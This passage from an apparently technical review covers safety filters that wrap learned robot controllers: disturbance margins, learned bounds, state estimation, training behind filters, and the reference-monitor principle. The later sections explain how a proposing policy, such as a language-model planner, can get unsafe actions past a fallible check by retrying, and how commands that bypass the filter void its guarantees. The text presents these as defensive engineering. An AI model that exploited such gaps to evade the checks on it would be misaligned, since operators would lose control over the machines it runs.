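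The margin depends on the controller as well as the disturbance. If the platform's controller closed only a tenth of the gap per step, the drift could reach 0.2 and $v$ could not exceed 0.8. Without feedback, the pushes would add up forever and no margin would be large enough.

### Disturbances in barrier and backup filters

A barrier filter needs its condition to hold for every possible disturbance:

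$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g_1(x)u+g_2(x)w\big)+\alpha(h(x))\ge 0\quad\text{for every } w\in W.$$

This is an infinite list of constraints, but the left-hand side is linear in $w$. If $W$ is a box or another convex shape with flat faces, the lowest value therefore occurs at a corner, and the filter needs only one constraint per corner. If $W$ is a ball of radius $\bar d$ and the disturbance adds directly to $\dot x$, the worst case lowers the left-hand side by $\bar d\,\|\nabla h(x)\|$, and *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026) subtracts this amount.

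Suppose a slope or tailwind changes the acceleration of the car in front of the wall by $w$, where $w$ is between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. In the worst case, full braking then decelerates the car at only 0.9, so the engineer must first shrink the safe set, using $h=-1.8x_1-x_2^2$ for an approaching car. At $x=(-1,1)$ with $\alpha(h)=h$, the constraint is $u\le-0.4$ if $w=-0.1$ and $u\le-0.6$ if $w=0.1$. The filter has to satisfy both, so it brakes at 0.6, compared with 0.5 without the disturbance.

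With the old safe set, the condition at the boundary would have required $u\le-1.1$, which is stronger braking than the brakes can deliver. Hobbs and colleagues' definition of a robust barrier function allows any input value, so engineers must check the actuator limits separately.

When there are disturbances, a filter that simulates a backup controller has to check more than one path. From a speed of 1.2, for example, the car needs between 0.65 and 0.80 units to stop, depending on the disturbance. The filter therefore computes a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time, and checks that the whole set is safe. Exact reachable sets are hard to compute, so programs use a simpler, slightly larger shape. Hobbs and colleagues describe a method that finds an enclosing box from a single simulation of a system with twice as many variables. Every corner of the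 final box must then lie in the backup's invariant region, and for a machine with 13 state variables the box has 8,192 corners.

*Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups* (2026) tested a reachable set on a small quadrotor. The disturbance bound on each axis was the largest value from ten calibration flights. In eight further flights, no disturbance exceeded this bound, and the attitude errors stayed inside the computed set in all 14,099 measured frames. However, all the flights used the same manoeuvre, and the bound is not a physical limit on the disturbance.

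A filter's model can also assume the wrong kind of behaviour. In a hardware test from *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a reachability filter steered a four-legged robot near a drone. The filter's model assumed the drone would keep its heading and speed, and the two collided when the drone turned into the robot's path.

### Bounds learned from data

Engineers often do not know how large a disturbance can get, so they estimate a bound from measurements. They commonly use a Gaussian process, which treats the disturbance as a random function of the state. It uses the measurements to estimate the disturbance at every state, with an uncertainty that is small near the data and large far from it. *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses these estimates and uncertainties to derive an error bound that holds with a chosen probability throughout a stated region,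 such as a tube around the planned path.

That probability depends on an assumption about smoothness. The engineer chooses a function that describes how similar the force should be at neighbouring states, and the bound is valid only if the real force is at least that smooth. A sudden change, such as a wheel hitting a kerb, can violate the assumption. There is no bound outside the stated region.

Conformal prediction assumes nothing about the shape of the force. A program records the sizes of the model's recent prediction errors and uses a high quantile of them as the bound. With 99 recorded errors, for example, there is at least a 90% probability that the next one will be no larger than the 90th smallest.

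The assumption here is that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that they could equally well have occurred in any order. Data from a moving machine usually violate this, because a gust, for example, produces a run of large errors. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (Liu, Zhang and Lin, 2026) assumes exchangeability only within a short sliding window of data from a robot arm. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) gives recent errors more weight. Both methods adapt when conditions drift, but errors at the start of a sudden gust can still exceed any bound based on the calm before it.

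Another problem is that these probabilities apply only to a single moment. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calculates the probability for a whole run, assuming independent samples of the disturbance. If each step is safe with 90% probability, the guarantee for 20 steps is only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. To be safe for an hour with 99% probability, a filter that runs 100 times a second can fail in at most about three steps in 100 million. A conformal bound that strict needs around 36 million recorded errors, or 100 hours of data collected under unchanging conditions.

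Failures are much rarer than such figures suggest, because one disturbance above the bound seldom pushes the system over a limit. In simulation, the paper's filters failed far less often than the theory permitted. The paper also reports a test with a real four-legged robot on a slanted ramp covered in slippery plates. The filter used disturbance data from 5,000 steps on the course and kept the robot within its limits in four of five runs. With no filter, or with one that assumed no disturbance, the robot consistently slid out of the permitted strip.

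### A small drone in strong wind

Pan and colleagues measured both the protection and the drawbacks of a safety filter on a 38-gram quadrotor. The quadrotor flew a figure of eight around two obstacles while three fans blew air across its path at 7.6 metres a second. It had to stay at least one metre from the centre of each obstacle. A neural network learned the wind's effect, and the filter added a margin for the network's remaining error. The bound on that error was its 90% quantile over roughly the last second of flight, updated ten times a second.

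They compared this filter with a worst-case filter, which estimates a bound on the whole disturbance and does not try to predict it, and with older adaptive filters that fit the wind to a simple formula. The averages over five trials were:

| Filter | Time spent too close | Average distance from the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, no wind | 0% | 0.13 m |
| Worst-case | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive, simple formula (two versions) | 53% | 0.06 m |
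| Network trained in flight, early start | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Network trained in flight, later start | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Network trained beforehand, first stage | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Network trained beforehand, second stage | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

In wind, the worst-case filter kept the drone twice as far away as in still air. The better of the two networks trained in flight removed most of that extra distance, but the drone spent about six times as long too close, roughly half a second of a 150-second flight. Pan and colleagues write that the filter with the pretrained network preserved safety throughout, but their figures contradict this. Even the worst-case filter had brief violations, because its bound also came from recent data rather than a known maximum.

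The hardware tests provide little evidence about the theorem, because they used a narrower bound than the proven one. The proven bound requires known limits on how quickly the disturbance and the motion can change, while the narrower one relies on estimating the true disturbance from successive noisy measurements. In a simulation with a changing disturbance, the filter with the proven bound was even more cautious than the worst-case filter it was meant to improve on. It kept the robot 2.6 metres from the obstacle on average, compared with 1.6 metres for the worst-case filter and 0.36 metres for the filter with the narrower bound.

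### Sampling and delay

A barrier filter can react too late between updates, as it did for the car with the steep $\alpha$. To prevent this, engineers can calculate how far $h$ could fall before the next update and require at least that much margin. A simulated backup path poses a similar problem because the filter checks it only at separate points. Hobbs and colleagues point to a method that tightens the limits at those points enough to cover the motion between them.

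*Discrete-Time Implementation of Explicit Reference Governor* (2024) shows what happens when the gain of such a governor is too large, using a Parrot Bebop 2 drone whose position had to stay below 1 in one direction. The drone exceeded this limit with a fixed gain of 0.4. A fixed gain of 0.08 kept it within the limit, but it approached its target slowly. Varying the gain during the flight also kept the drone within the limit, and it converged faster.

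Sensing, computing and transmission also take time, and Gao and colleagues note that a target can be out of date before the robot acts on it. If the car's commands take effect 0.1 seconds late, a command for full acceleration may already be on its way, so the highest safe speed at 1.75 units from the wall drops from 1.87 to 1.68.

A filter that records the commands it has sent can avoid most of this loss. It predicts the state when the new command will take effect and filters from that state, so it needs a margin only for the disturbance's possible effect during the delay. In the simulations of *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026), the delay is 0.1 seconds and gusts can accelerate the quadrotor by up to 1.5 metres per second squared, so a gust can change its speed by up to 0.15 metres per second before a command takes effect.

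Slow actuators can matter more than slow computers. A quadrotor has to tilt before it can push itself sideways. In the same simulations, the direction of its thrust began to change 0.047 seconds after a command and then turned at about 3 radians a second, so a turn through a right angle took 0.56 seconds. A drone flying at 5 metres a second covers nearly 3 metres in that time. A safe set computed as if thrust could change direction instantly would include states from which the drone can no longer avoid a collision.

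### Errors in the state estimate

So far the filter has had the exact state, but in practice it has only an estimate. If the estimation error has a known bound, engineers can treat it much like a disturbance. Suppose the platform's position sensor is wrong by up to 0.01. The controller closes half of the measured gap, so the sensor error adds up to 0.005 per step to the push of 0.02. The possible drift rises from 0.04 to 0.05, so $v$ may not exceed 0.95.

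Sensors often measure only some of the state variables, so an observer estimates the others by running the model alongside the machine and correcting it with each new measurement. Garone and colleagues show that for a stable linear observer the set of possible errors settles to a fixed size, so engineers can subtract it from the limits in advance. A governor can also work without measurements, because the effect of the starting state fades in a stable loop, but the margins then grow with the size of the disturbance. In a simulation from *Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems using Online Convex Optimization* (2026), a governor with tightened limits kept a robot within its constraints despite noisy measurements.

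A barrier filter must find one command that is acceptable in every state the robot might actually be in. If the car's estimated state is $(-1,1)$ and each number could be off by 0.1, it may actually be at $(-0.9,1.1)$. With no other disturbance, the filter must then brake at 0.73 instead of 0.5. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) warns that such a command becomes harder to find as the error grows, and may not exist even where the exact state would allow one. For example, a vehicle that might be close to a wall on its left or to one on its right has no safe direction to steer. State uncertainty therefore also limits which of a learned controller's commands a filter can accept.

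*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that a filter can keep the true state safe when it has only a state estimate and a bound on the estimation error. Each new measurement makes the estimate jump slightly, which can cause chatter near the boundary. Adding a margin for these jumps reduced the chatter. If the noise is random and has no strict bound, safety can be guaranteed only with some probability. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (Lin and Egerstedt, 2026) derives a bound on the probability that a system with noisy motion and noisy measurements stays safe for a finite time.

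### When the filter and the controller share a sensor

Margins work for errors of limited size. If a camera system fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from the state, and a slightly larger safety distance does not help. If the filter gets its state from the same camera system as the learned controller, the controller will command the car to drive on and the filter will let the command through.

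If the controller and the filter share sensors, a single fault can disable both, which is called a common-mode failure. Suppose the controller's perception misses one pedestrian in a thousand. If the filter has its own sensors with the same miss rate, and the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. If they share the camera system, both miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and the filter adds no protection against this fault.

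*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, lists shared data and shared internal representations as sources of common-mode failure. It argues that a model used to evaluate a controller gives useful evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of that controller. A second camera is not enough if fog blinds both cameras or the same neural network processes both images. A radar or contact switch works on a different physical principle, so it is more likely to fail at different times from the camera.

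A separate sensor can also be a weak point if it is the only one, as in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic trim system relied on a single angle-of-attack reading. Al-Eryani (2026) proves in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that when some measurements may be corrupted, the guarantee depends on having enough trustworthy channels to determine whether the system is still safe.

### The cost of caution

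Critics say worst-case margins make filters too cautious to be useful. Liu and colleagues make this complaint about fixed disturbance bounds, and the example of the drone in the wind supports it. The platform's governor wastes part of the range because it has to allow for the worst push in either direction. If the real push is a steady 0.02, directed away from the upper limit, a target of 0.96 brings the platform only to 0.92. If its model included this push, the governor could set the target to 1.04 and use the whole range.

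Allowing for model error and disturbances sometimes makes a filter only slightly more conservative. In the hardest stress test in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026), the filter had a torque margin of 0.007 newton metres under worst-case bounds. With perfect knowledge of the actual disturbance and model error, the margin would have been 0.054. The actuator could deliver 1.18, so using worst-case bounds reduced the margin by about 4% of the available torque. But it also left the filter very close to the point where no command would have satisfied its constraints.

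Too large a margin can therefore be unsafe. In the simulations in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, the filters with fewer violations generally stopped having an acceptable command at smaller disturbances than the other filters did.

The most promising remedy is to estimate the disturbance during operation and keep a margin only for the error in the estimate. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) does this for a simulated quadrotor. If the disturbance is constant, the error and the extra margin both shrink to zero. The guarantee is firm if the engineer knows how fast the disturbance can change. Liu and colleagues instead estimate that rate from recent data, which avoids an overly pessimistic guess but makes the guarantee probabilistic. The drone experiment suggests that learned bounds are worth using where a brief violation is tolerable, but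 engineers have good reason to accept the wider margin where a single violation could kill someone.

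## Putting a filter around a learned controller

Where the filter belongs depends on what the learned controller sends. If it sends only references to a conventional feedback loop that engineers have verified, governor theory applies unchanged, however bad the references are. If the network itself closes the loop, the loop can't be assumed stable, and the filter has to check the network's commands instead of the references.

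### Above the loop or inside it

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) places a learned policy above a quadrotor's conventional attitude controller. The policy chooses only the desired pitch angle, and the controller turns the aircraft to that angle. When the attitude controller was fast enough, the probability of failure fell to zero from every starting condition tested.

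Like the walking policy described earlier, most reinforcement-learning policies for robots seem to send target joint positions to conventional motor controllers. But as *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) points out, the policy learned its behaviour with those controllers in the loop, so engineers cannot analyse the two separately.

A governor can enforce limits on joint angles because each joint settles when its target stops changing. But a robot may fall over if its joint targets freeze in mid-stride, so holding the last target is not a safe fallback for a limit on balance. Enforcing the balance limit requires a safe set for the whole robot.

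Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that the largest models should not directly control a machine. In their design, a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as a large language model) helps interpret the scene and plan, and a Simplex layer underneath handles safety. However, robot developers are also training such models to output movements directly, so filters have to work with both arrangements.

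### A governor for an imitation of predictive control

Model predictive control can be too slow for a small processor, so engineers sometimes train a neural network to imitate it. The network is fast, but its errors can violate constraints. *A safety governor for learning explicit MPC controllers from data* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts governor theory to this case, even though the network is inside the loop.

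Their method borrows stability from a conventional linear controller with gain $K$. For each target $v$, this controller would bring the machine to a steady state $\bar x_v$ with steady input $\bar u_v$. At every step, the safety governor looks for the target that makes the conventional controller's command most similar to the network's command $u_{\text{NN}}$:

$$\min_v\ \|u-u_{\text{NN}}(x)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad u=K(x-\bar x_v)+\bar u_v,\quad (v,x)\in O_\infty.$$

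Here $O_\infty$ is the set of safe pairs of target and state for the conventional loop. The machine always receives a command $u$ that the conventional controller could have given. The governor can keep the same $v$ if the network's next command is useless, so the problem always has a solution. The proof covers machines with a known linear model and no disturbances.

For the platform on the rail, this restricts motion more than safety requires. Suppose the platform is at 0.35, must not pass 0.4, and the network commands a move of 0.1. The conventional controller closes half the gap to its target, and the highest safe target is 0.4, so the governor permits a move of 0.025. A filter that used the viability kernel would permit 0.05, because the platform can stop instantly at 0.4.

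Mao and colleagues trained a network on 100 examples from a predictive controller for a system with two state variables. The network and governor took 1.20 seconds to compute 50 steps, while the original controller, which planned ten steps ahead, took 8.53 seconds. The governor works from a considerably smaller set of states than the original controller, about the size of the set for a controller that plans three steps ahead.

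An older method, which corrects the network's command to keep the next state in the predictive controller's own feasible set, took 1.21 seconds. The governor's advantage over that method is that its set is easier to compute for systems with many state variables, not that it runs faster. The largest example had only four state variables, and both tests were simulations.

### Training with the filter in place

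A reinforcement learner has to try actions to find out what they do, and on a real machine some of them cause damage. A filter can prevent this damage during and after training. Many researchers believed that a filter would lead to a worse policy because the learner could not explore freely. Others had reported that a policy that does not account for its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions, so that the machine chatters between the policy's commands and the filter's.

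Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a filter need not reduce final performance. They treat the filter as part of the environment. The learner proposes an action $u$, the filter $F$ turns it into a safe action $F(x,u)$, and the learner receives the reward for what actually happened. The theorem has four conditions:

- The safe set is non-empty and closed, and the functions involved satisfy some technical requirements.
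- Every training run starts inside the safe set.
- The machine's behaviour and the reward rule do not change over time, and rewards are bounded.
- The filter is perfect, in the sense defined earlier, and does not change over time.

Under these conditions, training never breaks a limit. A learning algorithm that converges without a filter also converges with one if it still explores enough. The resulting policy, used with the same filter, achieves as much long-run reward as the best policy that never breaks a limit.

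The proof compares two ways of choosing the best action. Let $U_s(x)$ be the set of safe actions in state $x$, $r$ the reward, $x'$ the next state, $V$ the value of a state, and $\gamma$ a discount slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Then

$$\sup_{u\in U}\big\{r(x,F(x,u))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big\}=\sup_{u\in U_s(x)}\big\{r(x,u)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big\}.$$

The left side of the equation describes a learner that can propose any action, which the filter then corrects, and the right side describes an ideal learner that chooses only among safe actions. The two sides are equal because a perfect filter can output every safe action and no unsafe ones. The best achievable value solves this equation at every state, so it is the same with the filter as for the ideal learner.

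If the filter is stricter than necessary, the left side covers fewer actions and the learner can lose performance. The earlier vehicle whose backup only turns left has to stay two units from a wall on its left, however long it trains behind that filter. The theorem also does not address how long learning takes. The older worry still applies to overly cautious filters and to policies trained without the filter they will later run behind.

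Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safe-learning tasks. In one task the car drives to a goal among pillars, and in the other it circles quickly inside a walled square. They repeated every training run with five random seeds. Each run lasted 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second.

One filter simulated a learned backup policy for 100 steps and checked that the car could stop. It allowed no violations. A second filter used only a learned value function and allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered method. Final rewards with both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. In the circling task, the simulating filter also led to faster learning and clearly higher rewards, probably because crashes took up no training time.

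The zero includes only violations that occurred while the car learned its task. It excludes the other two million simulated steps used to train the backup policy, before there was a filter to protect the car. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so the experiments support the theorem's practical advice but don't test the theorem.

### When the filter is learned too

The filter in Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, is itself a neural network. One network, the critic, estimates the worst harm $Q(x,u)$ that will follow if the robot takes action $u$ now and then acts as safely as possible. Positive values mean a violation. The filter network then learns to correct proposed actions by minimising

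$$\|u_{\text{act}}-u_{\text{des}}\|^2+\lambda\,\max\{Q(x,u_{\text{act}})+\delta,\ 0\},$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ a large weight. The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalises actions that the critic rates as unsafe. If every action is unsafe, the second term pushes the filter towards the least harmful one, so the design needs no separate fallback. The task policy trains behind this filter and receives only the task reward.

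Zhang and colleagues simulated a humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to follow speed commands while keeping its whole body out of a region that represented a person. In 4,096 runs per method, the robot stayed out of the region in 80.37% of runs without a filter and in 99.95%, or all but two, with the learned filter. The learned filter kept 97% of the unfiltered reward. With a conventional barrier filter built on a much simpler model, the robot stayed out in 99.71% of runs and earned almost the same reward.

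In a harder test, someone pushed the robot at the start. The robot stayed out of the region in 21.53% of runs without a filter, 84.52% with the most cautious barrier filter and 85.45% with the learned filter. The learned controller often let the robot fall away from the person instead of trying to stay upright, which counted as safe.

On the circling-car task, training the policy with the filter in place more than doubled the reward compared with adding the filter after training, from 9.0 to 19.2. It also raised the rate of safe runs from 98.4% to 100%. These results agree with the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues use to justify their design.

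But the theorem holds only for a perfect filter, and Zhang and colleagues state that theirs has no formal guarantee. The filter is also sensitive to the weight $\lambda$. On a simple problem with one position and one speed, cutting $\lambda$ to a quarter of its chosen value reduced the share of safe runs from 100% to 0.01%. They also ran demonstrations on a real humanoid but reported no violation statistics for them.

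### Dependence on the filter

If the car in front of the wall is trained with the filter on, full throttle and perfectly timed braking can earn the same reward, because the filter turns both into the same safe command. The reward then gives the policy no incentive to brake, so the car may drive into the wall if someone later switches the filter off.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, looked for this effect in 880 trained policies, using ten random seeds for each set-up. They tested every finished policy 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. In the docking tasks, a 12-kilogram spacecraft had to approach another one from at least 100 metres away and arrive at no more than 0.2 metres a second, while the filter enforced a speed limit that tightened with distance. With one learning algorithm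 and a Simplex filter that simulated its backup, the success rates were:

| Task | Penalty for filter interventions | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

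Subtracting a little reward for each intervention made policies less likely overall to become dependent on the filter, but some still did. In the two-dimensional task, this penalty also reduced success with the filter on. Dependence varied with the random seed too, so a developer who trains a single policy cannot tell from its set-up alone whether it is dependent, and has to test it in a simulator with the filter off.

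Simplex filters with an explicit safe set gave the best results in the study. They intervene later than barrier filters, so the learner gets more data on the effects of its own actions and more varied experience.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that a policy's dependence on the filter is not a problem if the filter stays on after training. The filter's own guarantee does still hold in that case. But designers often count the controller's good behaviour as a first layer of protection and the filter as a second. A policy that depends on the filter removes the first layer, so a fault in the filter is much more likely to cause an accident.

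Hamilton and colleagues also reran published comparisons using the original code and found that some had given the safe methods easier starting conditions or better tuning. Almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for this, which is a reason to treat claims in this field with caution.

### Retraining after a refused command

Refused commands can also be used to retrain the controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) added an adaptation module to the Simplex design. Whenever the backup takes over, the module starts retraining the neural controller while the machine is running. The reward penalises actions from which the backup could not recover, and a second switching rule later returns control to the retrained network.

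*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) kept this idea and compared two sources of training examples. The module can record what the backup does, or it can compute what the network would have done and simulate the result. Recording the backup is the paper's preferred method because it requires no simulation. Mixing in examples from the original training made the network's behaviour change more steadily. As in any Simplex design, retraining the network does not affect the safety argument.

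### Robots that work near people

Large robot policies usually learn from human demonstrations recorded without a filter. A filter added later can push the robot into situations that the demonstrations never covered. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) avoid this by letting the filter only slow or stop the robot along its intended path. The policies receive camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the robot does not give them unfamiliar inputs.

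A thousand times a second, the filter computes everywhere the person and the robot could be during the next piece of motion and the stop that would follow. If they could collide at a harmful speed, the robot carries out the most recent stopping manoeuvre that passed the check.

Römer and colleagues tested this on a Franka arm with two kinds of policy. Diffusion policies generate a short sequence of movements by gradually refining random noise. SmolVLA is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each row of the table covers 30 runs without the filter and 30 with it:

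| Task and policy | Success, unfiltered | Success, filtered | Time in violation, unfiltered | Time in violation, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person, diffusion | 77% | 80% | 67% | 0% |
| Taking blocks from a hand, diffusion | 100% | 97% | 32% | 0% |
| Taking blocks from a hand, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% | 0% |
| Feeding with a fork, diffusion | 63% | 63% | 85% | 0% |

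Every unfiltered run contained a violation, so none was both successful and safe. With the filter, 80% were on average. A violation means that the robot was moving too fast at a moment when the person could have reached it, not that it hit anyone. The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth.

None of the 120 filtered runs had a violation, but that result alone would be compatible with a true rate of about 2.5% of runs. The proof is stronger evidence, and it holds if the person moves no faster than assumed and the measurement and tracking errors stay within their bounds.

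By comparison, an arm with a barrier filter that steered it away from the person completed the sorting task in only 43% of runs. The filter often pushed the arm into positions that the policy could not recover from.

Other filters around learned policies give less complete protection. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%. Task success hardly changed, from 62.93% to 61.38%, and safe success rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. The collision figures include near misses inside a safety envelope. The share of runs with recorded contact fell from 53.85% to 13.17%.

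### When the filter and the task conflict

A filter can keep a robot safe but leave it stuck. In *VLPSA* (2026), some failures occurred because a vision-language-action policy chose the wrong object and kept trying to pick it up. The filter blocked each attempt, but being blocked did not lead the policy to choose another object. Braking along the intended path can also leave an arm stuck, because it waits in front of an obstacle that never moves. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work.

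Training can remove some of these conflicts. *SAGE* (2026) studied a team of robots carrying a load. Adding a barrier filter cut collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand steps but also reduced task success from 67.3% to 59.3%. With the same filter and a different training method, success rose to 71.0% and collisions fell to 0.5 per thousand steps.

Another remedy is to have the filter check the task as well. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car whose planner sometimes skipped a required checkpoint, entered a forbidden area or wasted its limited travel budget. These errors need not cause a crash, so a Simplex filter that checked only for driving hazards let them through. With that filter, the car completed 44% of its missions, no more than without a filter. A filter that also predicted whether the mission could still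 succeed raised the completion rate to 73%.

The improved filter needed more information, such as which checkpoints the car had already passed. It also had to predict a whole mission instead of a few seconds of motion. Each added requirement makes the filter more complicated and adds another reason a command can be rejected.

### Repeated proposals

A filter's guarantee is supposed to hold even if the controller changes. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out exactly when it does. They define a generator as anything that proposes actions, such as a learned policy or a language-model planner, and explicitly assume that it can reach the actuators only through the filter.

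The difficulty arises when the filter judges each proposal by a test that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the test accepts an unsafe action 5% of the time. Many modern planners respond to a refusal by proposing something else. If all their proposals are unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ proposals gets through is

$$1-(1-0.05)^k,$$

which is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50. The planner doesn't have to be trying to defeat the filter. Trying again is enough.

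How fast the risk grows depends on how the test's errors on different proposals are related. If the test errs on either all proposals or none, retrying adds no risk. In the worst case, no two errors occur together, and 20 proposals guarantee an unsafe acceptance.

Wan and colleagues therefore have the filter certify a set of actions before it considers any proposal. The filter passes a proposal if it is in the set and otherwise engages the backup. Their theorem covers the worst possible generator, which has access to the true state and the whole certified set, and so will propose an unsafe action whenever the set contains one. The probability that this generator gets an unsafe action executed equals the probability that the set contains one. A 5% error rate for the whole set therefore stays at 5% per decision, however many proposals the generator makes.

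Many classical filters, such as barrier filters, define a set of permitted commands that does not depend on the primary controller's command. A filter that relies on a learned critic is more vulnerable, because the critic scores individual actions and is wrong about some of them. A policy trained behind such a filter proposes a very large number of actions and may settle on ones that the critic wrongly accepts.

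For a whole run, Wan and colleagues bound the probability of a violation by

$$\Gamma+\sum_t\varepsilon_t+\eta.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the filter's estimated region, $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that the check goes wrong at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the remaining risk in the design, such as backup failure. The middle term adds up over a long run, like the per-step risks discussed earlier. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend making the check a fixed calculation that is correct for every state in the region, which makes this term zero and leaves state estimation as the only statistical part of the filter.

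The region must hold for all state variables together. If each of a drone's 13 variables has its own 95% interval and the errors are independent, all 13 intervals contain the true values at once only 51% of the time. The region must also stay valid when the controller changes. Wan and colleagues warn that conformal bounds calibrated on one controller's behaviour do not necessarily hold for another, so engineers may have to collect new data after retraining.

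A second theorem limits what any filter can do when two states look alike. Suppose an action is safe in state $A$ and unsafe in state $B$. Let $p$ be the probability that the filter certifies an unsafe action in $B$, $\beta$ the probability that it refuses the safe action in $A$, and $\delta$ a measure of how well the measurements distinguish the states, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

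$$p+\beta+\delta\ge 1.$$

If a camera in thick fog produces the same image whether the road is empty or a pedestrian is standing on it, then $\delta$ is 0. A filter that certifies an unsafe action at most 1% of the time must then reject normal-speed driving at least 99% of the time, even when the road is empty. If other measurements raise $\delta$ to 0.9, the filter may still have to reject it 9% of the time.

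The car can still operate safely in the fog by driving slowly enough to be safe in either state, or by handing over to a backup that stops it. Engineers can also rule out one of the two states in advance, for instance by using the car only on roads closed to pedestrians. Retraining the controller does not help, because the measurements do not contain the missing information.

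## Making the filter the only route to the actuators in software

Wan and colleagues explicitly assume that a learned policy can reach the actuators only through the filter. Every other proof described so far needs the same assumption. An invariance proof starts from an equation of motion, $\dot x=f(x,u)$, and shows that the system stays in the safe set as long as the filter has approved every input $u$. The equation does not describe the programs, memory and cables between the filter and the motor, so the proof cannot show that the motor receives the input the filter approved.

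In the earlier table, the car under the Simplex switch is 0.78 units from the wall at speed 1.2 after 0.2 seconds, and the switch commands full braking. If a diagnostic program with its own connection to the motor instead sends full acceleration for the next 0.1 seconds, the car ends up 0.655 units from the wall at speed 1.3, and $h$ falls from 0.12 to −0.38. Even if the filter has sole control from then on, the car hits the wall at a speed of about 0.62.

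Treating stray commands as a disturbance does not make the proof valid. If they can accelerate the car as hard as the brakes can slow it, they cancel the braking completely in the worst case, and no car moving towards the wall is safe at any distance. Engineers have to keep such commands from reaching the actuators and show separately that they have done so.

### The reference monitor

Computer-security engineers faced this problem half a century ago, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The Air Force feared that a legitimate user might write a program to get round the operating system's checks. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. "Reference" here means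 an attempt to use something, not a target value as in a reference governor.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking, and each has a counterpart for a safety filter:

- **It is always invoked.** For a safety filter, this is complete mediation. Anderson adds that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself be tamperproof and fully analysed. A calibration tool that drives the motors directly is therefore part of the trusted base.
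- **It is tamperproof.** No untrusted program may change the filter's code or parameters. One altered number can be enough. If something doubles the braking force in the filter's model, the computed stopping distance halves, and the filter brakes too late.
- **It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.** This applies to the filter and to everything that keeps other programs away from it. The rule in a Simplex switch is a single comparison, but the operating system underneath may be enormous.

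Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would make the monitor too big to analyse, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. It would not be tamperproof either, since testers had broken into the operating system several times.

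As Irvine points out in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, the concept does not address whether a policy is appropriate. If an engineer forgets to include the second wall in the filter's rules, the filter will let the car reverse into it, even with a reference monitor protecting the filter.

### What the protection has to cover

| Item | How it can fail | Protection in software |
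|---|---|---|
| Command channels | A remote-control link or diagnostic program sends commands straight to the motor | Only the filter can use the motor driver |
| Filter code and parameters | Another program overwrites the safe set or a limit | Other programs cannot write to the filter's memory |
| Sensor inputs | The learned controller's software gives the filter a wrong or outdated state | Sensor data go directly to the filter, with the time of measurement |
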